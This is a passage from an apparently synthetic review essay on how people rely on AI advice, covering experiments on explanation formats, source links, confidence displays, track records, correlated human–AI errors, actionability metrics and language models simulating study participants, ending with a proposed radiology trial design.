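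The formats also differed in how good the advice was. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a plain answer. Since radiologists followed about 90% of right advice, one extra right answer could account for as much as 4.5 of the 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from the quality of the advice in two ways. A statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct still favoured the steps. But in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the steps, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the plain answer, and the steps had no significant advantage. The steps' advantage over the plain answer and the list was also no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, though the paper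 reports one of these adjusted results for two different comparisons.

The list included the right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases, as often as the step-by-step text named it, but put it first in only 13. Radiologists seem to have treated the first entry as a recommendation, since they followed it 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look like a complete set, which discourages people from thinking of others. The wrong answers at the top of the lists may also have been more plausible, because the list's first entry was wrong in more cases than the answers in the other formats.

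This list resembles the shortlist in Miller's evaluative AI, but it ranks the options and includes arguments against the less likely ones before the radiologist has considered them. The result is a reason for caution about ranked lists in particular, and an unranked list with evidence for and against each option might work differently.

None of the groups did as well as GPT-4 alone, so even the best format did not produce complementary performance. GPT-4 is now old, but users of a more accurate model would still need a way to recognise its remaining errors.

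### Links and contradictions

Outside medicine, many claims in a written explanation are easier to look up. Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. They looked for sources when they wanted to verify a detail, and became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself within a reply or across replies.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people in the United States, who each answered eight factual questions with help from an invented AI called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta was right half the time. Its answers came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. The last column, calculated from the published averages, shows the share of all questions that people got right.

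| Theta's reply | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed with a bare answer more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed. They did not ask people for their own answer before showing them Theta's, so the table can't show how much of this agreement was reliance on Theta. The comparisons between rows are still fair, because everyone saw every type of reply.

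Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers but reduced agreement with wrong ones by ten points, and the difference between these two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002). This suggests some people were checking the answers.

Yet people clicked on a source only about 28% of the time when they had sources but no explanation. If clicking provided all the protection against wrong answers, it must have changed the minds of more than a third of those who clicked. This is plausible because 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when its answer conflicted with a source. Others said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Links can therefore make people trust an answer more even if they never open them, which would be dangerous if the linked pages were irrelevant or false.

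The sources in this experiment were real and relevant, and tended to be accurate. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation by Liu and colleagues, which found that AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and made unsupported statements, so users of real systems can expect less protection from sources.

When Theta was wrong, adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the sources' benefit. Agreement with wrong answers rose from 68.2% to 76.9%. Slightly fewer people clicked on a link, perhaps because a well-argued paragraph made the links seem unnecessary. Explanations also made people less curious. After a wrong answer, 65% of people who had seen only the answer wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% of those who had also seen an explanation.

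Participants also rated how much each reply helped them decide on their final answer, which Kim and colleagues call *actionability*. On a seven-point scale, replies with an explanation but no sources scored 5.14 when Theta was right and 5.32 when it was wrong. Replies with sources but no explanation scored 4.90 and 4.59, respectively. Participants therefore felt that explanations helped them decide more than sources did, although it was sources that helped them avoid Theta's mistakes.

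Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. Another stated that all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, then mentioned that echidnas don't. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation.

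These contradictions occurred naturally in the explanations for three questions, which may have differed from the other nine in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence about sources. It also applies only when the model contradicts itself. A better model might do so less often and still be wrong, leaving the reader with a consistent argument for a false answer.

### What lets a reader catch an error?

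The evidence is strongest for sources, because Kim and colleagues varied them independently of everything else and found that people shown sources agreed more with right answers and less with wrong ones. It is next strongest for visible contradictions, which people can spot by reading carefully, without outside knowledge. Software could help by placing conflicting statements side by side, though Kim and colleagues advise testing such designs on users first. The evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps people reject wrong advice is weak, since radiologists accepted GPT-4's wrong diagnoses as often with the steps as without them.

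Steps may still help when the reader can check them and the check answers the question. Anyone can divide 213 million by 430 million and see that the result is less than two thirds. A lay person can also check that a mole is asymmetrical, but that doesn't establish that the mole is cancerous. An explanation based on such facts can pass every check the reader can make and still support the wrong answer.

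## Do people learn more from the AI's track record than from its explanations?

A clerk who can't check the AI's reasons may still be able to judge how reliable it is. The bank could show the clerk how often the AI has been right and how confident it is in each recommendation, or tell the clerk afterwards whether the advice was correct. This information is relevant to whether the clerk should follow a recommendation, even though it doesn't explain the recommendation.

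An AI's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the AI is right at each level of confidence. Suppose a calibrated AI makes 100 loan recommendations, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. Then 54 of the 60 and 24 of the 40 are right, which gives an overall accuracy of 78%. Suppose also that a clerk is right 70% of the time on both kinds of application. If the clerk knows only the AI's overall accuracy, the best choice is to follow the AI every time. A clerk who also sees the confidence can follow the AI on the 60, decide the other 40 alone, and expect to be right 82 times (54 + 28) instead of 78. The overall accuracy doesn't help the clerk decide which recommendations to doubt, because it is the same for every application.

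Calibrated confidence is useful to the clerk only if it varies between recommendations. An AI that reported 78% confidence in every recommendation would be perfectly calibrated, but the clerk would learn nothing beyond its overall accuracy. If the AI overstated its confidence, reporting 99% and 90% instead of 90% and 60%, a clerk who believed it would follow every recommendation. Even when the figures are accurate, six of the 60 high-confidence recommendations are wrong, and the clerk cannot tell which. *Adjust for Trust* does not isolate the harm done by overconfidence, because its overconfident AI was also less accurate than its calibrated one (64% compared with 71%).

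### Which performance figures help?

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) discusses a controlled study with 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Showing people how the AI had performed on similar past cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Stating the AI's overall accuracy, which is the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions.

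A record of similar cases can contradict the AI's stated confidence. A bank clerk might see a recommendation made with 90% confidence and learn that the AI was right about only 12 of the last 20 applicants like this one. But 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 40% to 80%. The bank therefore needs many past cases with known outcomes, and it has to decide which ones count as similar.

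Participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system better. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn when to rely on an AI through exposure, not explanation. People's ratings of their own understanding are limited evidence for this, because they may not reflect what people have learned. Solans, Castillo and Monreale (2022), in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, found a similar mismatch in a game that required no prior expertise. The system's accuracy affected how people used its suggestions more than it affected their stated willingness to accept them.

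Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared confidence and performance displays with explanations. They asked 108 people to make 20 meal choices for managing diabetes. For each choice, participants answered alone, then with the AI's advice, and then with the advice and one of six kinds of support:

- a written explanation
- a visual explanation that highlighted parts of the picture
- the AI's confidence, alongside an estimate of the user's own
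- a request for the user's own confidence and a guess at the AI's
- questions from the AI that prompted reflection
- a chart comparing the AI's past performance with the user's

Participants judged the advice poorly. When the AI was wrong, they abandoned 94 of the 203 right answers they had given on their own (46%). When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%).

Adding confidence levels raised accuracy (p = 0.004) and made people follow the AI more. Chen and colleagues report that reliance also became more appropriate, because people followed correct advice more and wrong advice less. The performance chart had no such effect. People continued to follow wrong advice, and the gain in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.092), although the paper's abstract lists the chart among the kinds of support that significantly improved performance.

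These results are weak evidence for choosing one display over another. Only 18 users received each kind of support, and a significant gain in one group but not in another doesn't show that the two groups differ. The paper's results on trust are also inconsistent. Its table of ratings shows a significant fall in trust among people who saw the performance chart, but the text attributes the same fall to the AI's questions. Confidence levels don't always help, either. In a reasoning task reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), neither predicted probabilities nor explanations measurably improved accuracy more than showing the AI's prediction alone.

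### What happens when people learn the true answers

People can also form their own estimate of an AI's reliability if they find out whether its advice was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four preregistered experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those again.

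In the first three experiments, the adviser was a language model, GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. Depending on the group, it was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Some participants learned the true answer after each conversation, and others never did.

In the first experiment, 123 students received true answers, and in the second, another 128 did not. Both used a fifth question on which participants had little confidence. The third randomly assigned 420 students to receive true answers or not, and used a fifth question that participants had answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average). Some of these students saw a one-line hint naming an answer instead of having a conversation. The table shows how often people adopted the AI's answer to the fifth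 question.

| Fifth question and form of advice | True answers given, AI right so far | True answers given, AI wrong so far | No true answers, AI right so far | No true answers, AI wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, conversation | 95% | 61% | 90% | 89% |
| High confidence, conversation | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| High confidence, hint only | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

When people learned the true answers, they relied much less on an AI that had been wrong four times, but otherwise its record made no significant difference. The third experiment is the better evidence for this because random assignment rules out differences between the groups of students.

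Trust seems to have started high and fallen when people saw the AI make errors. In the first experiment, the always-wrong AI persuaded participants who disagreed with it 56% of the time on the first question and 35% on the fourth. But it persuaded 61% of them on the fifth question, where they were less sure of themselves.

People learned from feedback how much to trust the AI in general, but not whether its next answer was right. In the third experiment, two thirds of those who had just seen the AI get four questions right gave up a correct answer they had been confident about when the AI disagreed. A good track record can therefore make people more likely to accept an AI's occasional mistakes.

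Conversations with the AI were more persuasive than hints, even when the AI was wrong. On the first four questions, among people who never learned the true answers, the AI won 81% of disagreements when it argued for a right answer and 48% when it argued for a wrong one. When it gave only hints, it won 25% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. People could evidently judge some of the arguments, at least on questions they felt sure about, but recognising bad arguments did not make them trust the AI less on the fifth question.

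The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other online participants given the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone seeking advice learned the true answers. Across all questions, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. On the final question, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

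People may give human advisers less credit for a good record because the humans' arguments are weaker. Human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when defending a true answer and 33% when defending a false one, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI. But the human advisers were not experts, so a doctor or an experienced colleague might get more credit for a good record. The experiment also had no adviser who was always wrong, so it doesn't show whether people would abandon a bad human adviser faster than a bad AI.

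In all the experiments, the researchers told the AI to be as convincing as possible and allowed it to make false statements. The rates in the table are therefore not estimates of how often ordinary chatbots mislead people.

### True answers that come late or never

Immediate feedback of this kind is rare outside experiments. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask AI about things they don't know, and that the results of financial or dietary advice may take a long time to appear. Results can also have several causes, so someone who follows advice on a job application and is rejected can't tell whether the advice was bad. Many historical, personal and political questions never get a definite answer.

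A loan clerk also gets one-sided feedback. The bank eventually learns whether a borrower repays, but it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The clerk can therefore discover that the AI was wrong to recommend approval, but hardly ever that it was wrong to recommend refusal.

Someone needs true answers to calculate an AI's accuracy for a performance display or to check whether its confidence scores are calibrated. A developer can get these answers from old cases, but the figures may no longer hold when the economy or the mix of applicants changes.

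### When people and AI make the same mistakes

When people can't see the correct answers, they may treat agreement with the AI as confirmation. How much it confirms depends on whether they and the AI make the same mistakes. Suppose a clerk judges applications correctly 60% of the time and the AI does so 78% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they are right in 84% of the cases where they agree. If the AI errs only on applications that the clerk also gets wrong, the figure drops to 73%, below the AI's overall accuracy.

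Such overlap is plausible. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports a study in which AI models making clinical recommendations showed biases like those of doctors, often to a greater degree. This is a reason not to assume that the errors of doctors and AI are independent, though it does not establish that both would be wrong about the same patients.

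Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model what happens when people overlook the fact that they and an AI share evidence. In a hypothetical example, a clerk is deciding whether to approve an application. The applicant's short employment history has a weight of evidence of 1.39 in favour of refusal, and a signed job offer, which only the clerk has seen, has a weight of 2.00 in favour of approval. The clerk should approve, by a margin of 0.61. The AI recommends refusal because of the employment history alone. If the clerk treats this recommendation as new evidence and adds another 1.39 for refusal, the employment history is counted twice and the balance becomes 0.78 in favour of refusal.

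In the model, a person who ignores the overlap decides by the sign of

ℓ<sub>H</sub> + β ℓ<sub>A</sub>

where ℓ<sub>H</sub> is the total weight of the person's own evidence, ℓ<sub>A</sub> is the total weight of the AI's evidence, and β is the person's trust in the AI, with 1 meaning full trust. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. AI assistance lowers accuracy if the AI's evidence is less informative than the person's by a large enough margin, meaning that it falls below (β + 2λ − 2) ÷ β of the person's level.

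If λ is 0.9 and β is 1, this threshold is 0.8. An AI that is less than about 74% accurate would then do harm to someone who is right 76% of the time alone. With half as much trust, that figure falls to about 71%, so trusting the AI less offers some protection against counting evidence twice. The harm is small, however, since the formulas give a loss of less than one percentage point at worst in this example.

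This danger follows from the model's assumptions, although *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), from MIT's news office, presents it as a key finding and gives the example of a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. The data point to a different problem. Kong and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with a chatbot. The estimated overlap was only 0.07 with GPT-4o and 0.13 with a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. They could not estimate precisely how far people allowed for the overlap, but they could reject the assumption that people ignored it completely.

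Participants' main mistake was to trust the AI too little, giving its evidence about a quarter of the ideal weight. Help from the chatbots still raised their accuracy from 61% to 82%, but people using GPT-4o scored 85.1%, less than the 88.4% GPT-4o scored alone. They followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements, which was not often enough here but would be far too often with an AI that was always wrong, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

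Kong and colleagues also simulated a decision rule for these disagreements that used only the person's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on each question. With GPT-4o, the rule would have followed the AI in about 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With the weaker model, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the participants. The researchers attribute this to participants being able to read the chatbot's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do.

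## How can one tell whether an explanation is actionable?

Designers usually call an explanation actionable because of what it contains. A counterfactual, for example, identifies an input that a user could check, but that does not show that users check it or that checking improves their decisions. To make the claim that an explanation is actionable testable, a designer has to specify what information it gives, what users should do with that information and what should improve as a result.

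### Linking information to actions

In *Why Don't You Do Something About It?*, Mansi and Riedl (2023) drew ten categories of information from 11 surveys of explainable AI and listed actions a user might take in response to each. These include mental actions, such as deciding whether to keep using the system, and outward ones, such as asking for more information or contesting a decision. They list only 13 different outward actions.

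For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed 14 potential users, nine doctors and five computer science teachers, for an average of 72 minutes each. The doctors imagined using an AI system that recommends drug doses, and the teachers imagined using one that places students in courses of different levels. Each participant looked at a mock-up of the system's screen and described what they would do with the information. The researchers sorted the answers into 12 categories of information and 60 kinds of action. Half of these actions are mental, such as judging how well the model performs.

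One of the 12 categories is "alternative outcomes with the model", meaning how different inputs would lead to different outputs, which is what a counterfactual provides. Participants wanted this information to learn which outcomes were possible, change a decision or ask for support with the system, for instance by reporting an error. A designer can use this category to predict what people will do with an explanation. Suppose the AI recommends refusing a loan, and the explanation is that $5,000 less debt would have led to approval. The designer might predict that clerks will compare the debt in the file with the applicant's latest statement and correct any mistake. To test this, they can plant outdated debt figures in some files and count how many clerks find them with and without the explanation.

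The interviews also revealed a gap in earlier research. At most two of the surveys mentioned information from outside the system, such as the interest rates other banks charge. But the doctors and teachers mentioned outside sources, such as medical guidelines and state teaching standards, more than any other category. They wanted to compare the AI's output with something they already trusted. The Theta experiment, in which links to sources helped people reject wrong answers, suggests that such comparisons would be useful.

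However, the catalogue records only what people said they would do. The mock-up did not respond to clicks, and nobody made a real decision. More than 80% of the actions people described were mental. One doctor said that information about the model's variables would increase their trust in it, which Mansi and colleagues counted as an action. By that standard, an explanation that did nothing except increase trust would be actionable. In *Show me the evidence*, people who trusted the AI more followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43) but used the underlying evidence less (−0.29), so greater trust may come with less checking. The catalogue also doesn't distinguish between changing a decision for the better and changing it for the worse. In Orgad and colleagues' terms, the catalogue can make a claim more concrete but can't validate it.

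Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, include the improvement in their measure for explanations that recommend actions to people affected by a decision:

score = average of (follows × benefit)

*Follows* is 1 for someone who carries out the recommendation and 0 for someone who doesn't, and *benefit* is the result of carrying it out. Suppose that 70 of 100 rejected applicants would follow advice to move debt to a relative who doesn't report it, and 20 would follow advice to pay the debt off. If the benefit is getting the loan, counted as 1, moving the debt scores 0.7 and paying it off scores 0.2. If the benefit is becoming more likely to repay, moving the debt scores 0 and paying it off scores 0.2. Which advice is better therefore depends on whether the designer values what König and colleagues call acceptance or improvement.

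### What satisfaction ratings miss

Asking people whether an explanation helped is much easier than observing what they do with it. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether people's ratings can distinguish a useful explanation from a *placebic* one, which sounds like an explanation but adds no information. The idea of a placebic explanation comes from psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, who found that people readily accept an uninformative excuse when the inconvenience to them is small.

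The 189 participants learned to choose the age at which fictional people should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. Waiting increases the monthly payments, but someone with a short life expectancy may receive more in total by claiming early. Participants practised on ten scenarios and saw the best age after each one. A third saw no explanation. Another third also saw a placebic explanation, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run. The rest also saw an explanation that the researchers call actionable, for example that this person will live long and should therefore wait for higher monthly payments. Everyone then answered ten new scenarios without explanations and earned a bonus for accuracy.

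| Explanation during practice | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

In the test, people who had seen actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had seen placebic ones. They also earned significantly higher bonuses than people who had seen no explanations, but the difference in errors between these two groups was not quite significant (p = 0.07). People who had seen placebic explanations did no better than those who had seen none.

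Even so, the two groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Their ratings of how much the explanations had helped them understand the scenarios did not differ significantly either, although Shymanski and colleagues could not show that these ratings were equivalent. People who made smaller errors did tend to think that the practice had prepared them better. But participants gave these ratings after seeing their test results, so they may have been rating their own scores.

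The size of the benefit is uncertain. The average errors of the two groups with explanations differed by 0.53 years in the test, but they already differed by 0.41 years during practice. The explanations may have started to help during practice, because people saw one after every scenario. But the researchers did not measure anyone's skill beforehand, so one group may have been slightly better from the start.

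"Actionable" also has a different meaning here, because these explanations contained part of the rule behind the right answer. People could apply that rule later, but the experiment did not test reliance, because they never had to decide whether to accept advice that might be wrong. It does show that ratings can fail to reflect a difference in learning. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, argue that even tests of how well people understand an AI are a poor guide to how well they decide with its help. For instance, Röber and colleagues' interval counterfactuals improved people's own price estimates but not their predictions of the AI's estimates.

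### Can language models stand in for people?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers simulate the participants. Kenny and colleagues adapted five human studies of explanations, replacing the participants with 14 multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. They checked whether each model's results ranked the explanations in the same order as the human results.

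The study of reliance came from an experiment by Valerie Chen and others, in which people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. They were most accurate when they saw the AI's advice with two similar cases, less accurate with no AI, and least accurate when the advice came with feature attributions. Four of the 14 models reproduced this order exactly, nine swapped two neighbouring conditions, and one had a tie. A random ordering of three conditions would match exactly one time in six, or for about two of the 14 models. But random ordering would also put about seven models closer to the reverse of the human order, and none were.

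On a second reliance task, guessing people's professions from short biographies, the models were so accurate alone that advice could barely help them, and Kenny and colleagues left the task out of their main results. The models did better in a study of teaching, where eight of them ranked the types of explanation in the same order as people did, with counterfactuals first. In a study of how explanations help people improve a model's training data, Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet came closer to reversing the human order, although both had matched it exactly on reliance and teaching. So a model that simulates people well in one study may not do so in another.

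Even if a model matched people exactly on the income task, that would not show that it relies on advice as they do, because the researchers compared overall accuracy, not how often the models accepted right and wrong advice. The condition without explanations also had no AI advice, so the comparison can't separate the effect of an explanation from that of the advice.

A model can get the scores wrong and still rank two explanations correctly. Kenny and colleagues show that this is guaranteed if

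|ε<sub>1</sub> − ε<sub>2</sub>| < |μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>2</sub>|

where μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>2</sub> are people's average scores with the two explanations, and ε<sub>1</sub> and ε<sub>2</sub> are the model's errors in reproducing them. In the teaching study, people scored 63.6% after counterfactual explanations and 61.4% after causal ones, a gap of 2.2 points. A model that overestimated these scores by 10 and 11 points would give 73.6% and 72.4%, which is the right order. If it overestimated them by 10 and 13 points, it would give 73.6% and 74.4%, and the order would reverse.

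Simulations are least dependable when the real differences are small. Across 26 comparisons, more models reproduced the human order when the gap in the human results was larger (a correlation of 0.54). The differences between types of explanation are often small, and Haag's meta-analysis detected none.

Simulated participants also tend to show effects that people don't. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. This is a serious problem for research on explanations, which often have no measurable effect. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that the models also do not react as people do to small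 rewordings that change the meaning. This matters because a placebic explanation may differ from a useful one by only a few words.

Simulations can still improve an experiment before anyone recruits participants. Hullman and colleagues suggest using them to find tasks that people might misunderstand and to choose between possible designs. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), researchers read the reasoning of simulated participants to check whether they interpret a question as intended. Kenny and colleagues also present their method as a complement to tests with people.

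### A test that would settle the comparison

Lee and Chew's stroke study included expert users, recorded users' first answers, and used AI advice known to be right or wrong. However, it added counterfactuals to feature explanations instead of comparing the two. A decisive test would keep those three features and compare counterfactuals with feature explanations.

Suppose radiologists are given 60 scans whose correct diagnoses are known from later tests. They diagnose each scan without AI, then see the AI's advice and can revise their answer. Researchers can then calculate relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance, and the radiologists' accuracy without AI. Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, which people may dislike and hospitals may not adopt, so another group should see the advice immediately. That group's final accuracy would show whether the result holds in ordinary use.

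The researchers would randomly assign the radiologists who answer first to one of four displays:

- the AI's diagnosis alone
- the diagnosis with a placebic explanation, for example that the AI compared the scan with earlier ones and chose the likeliest diagnosis
- the diagnosis with a model-focused explanation that lists the findings that weighed most
- the diagnosis with an actionable explanation that names one finding to re-examine and the diagnosis the AI would give without it

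The three explanations should have the same layout and tone and take equally long to read. The researchers should let the effort of checking the diagnosis vary, because an actionable explanation could help by reducing it. The placebic group shows how much of any effect comes from simply having something to read. The researchers should also predict in advance what radiologists will do with the actionable explanation, such as enlarging the part of the scan it mentions, and record whether they do it. If radiologists look again but their decisions don't improve, the explanation prompts an action that doesn't help.

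Such a test needs many more cases of wrong advice than the three in Cau and Spano's loan experiment or the five or so in Senoner and colleagues' radiology experiment. Suppose the AI is wrong about 20 of the 60 scans, radiologists are right 75% of the time alone, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. Each radiologist then provides about 15 cases with a right first answer and wrong advice (20 × 0.75), and 10 with a wrong first answer and right advice (40 × 0.25). Each group needs about 385 relevant cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in either measure, which means at least 26 radiologists per group for relative self-reliance and 39 for relative AI reliance. The true numbers would be higher because decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other.

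An AI that is wrong a third of the time may make radiologists more sceptical than they would be in a hospital. But if the AI were right on 90% of the scans, each radiologist would have only four or five cases where their first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, and each group would need at least 86 radiologists. A cheaper compromise is to run the main comparison with the less accurate AI and then check the result in a smaller group with a more accurate one.

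The result would favour actionable explanations if, compared with model-focused ones, they raised either relative self-reliance or relative AI reliance without lowering the other. If one rose and the other fell, the radiologists might only have become more sceptical of the AI or more compliant with it. The researchers would have to decide in advance how small a fall to ignore, since a fall that isn't statistically significant could still be large enough to harm patients.
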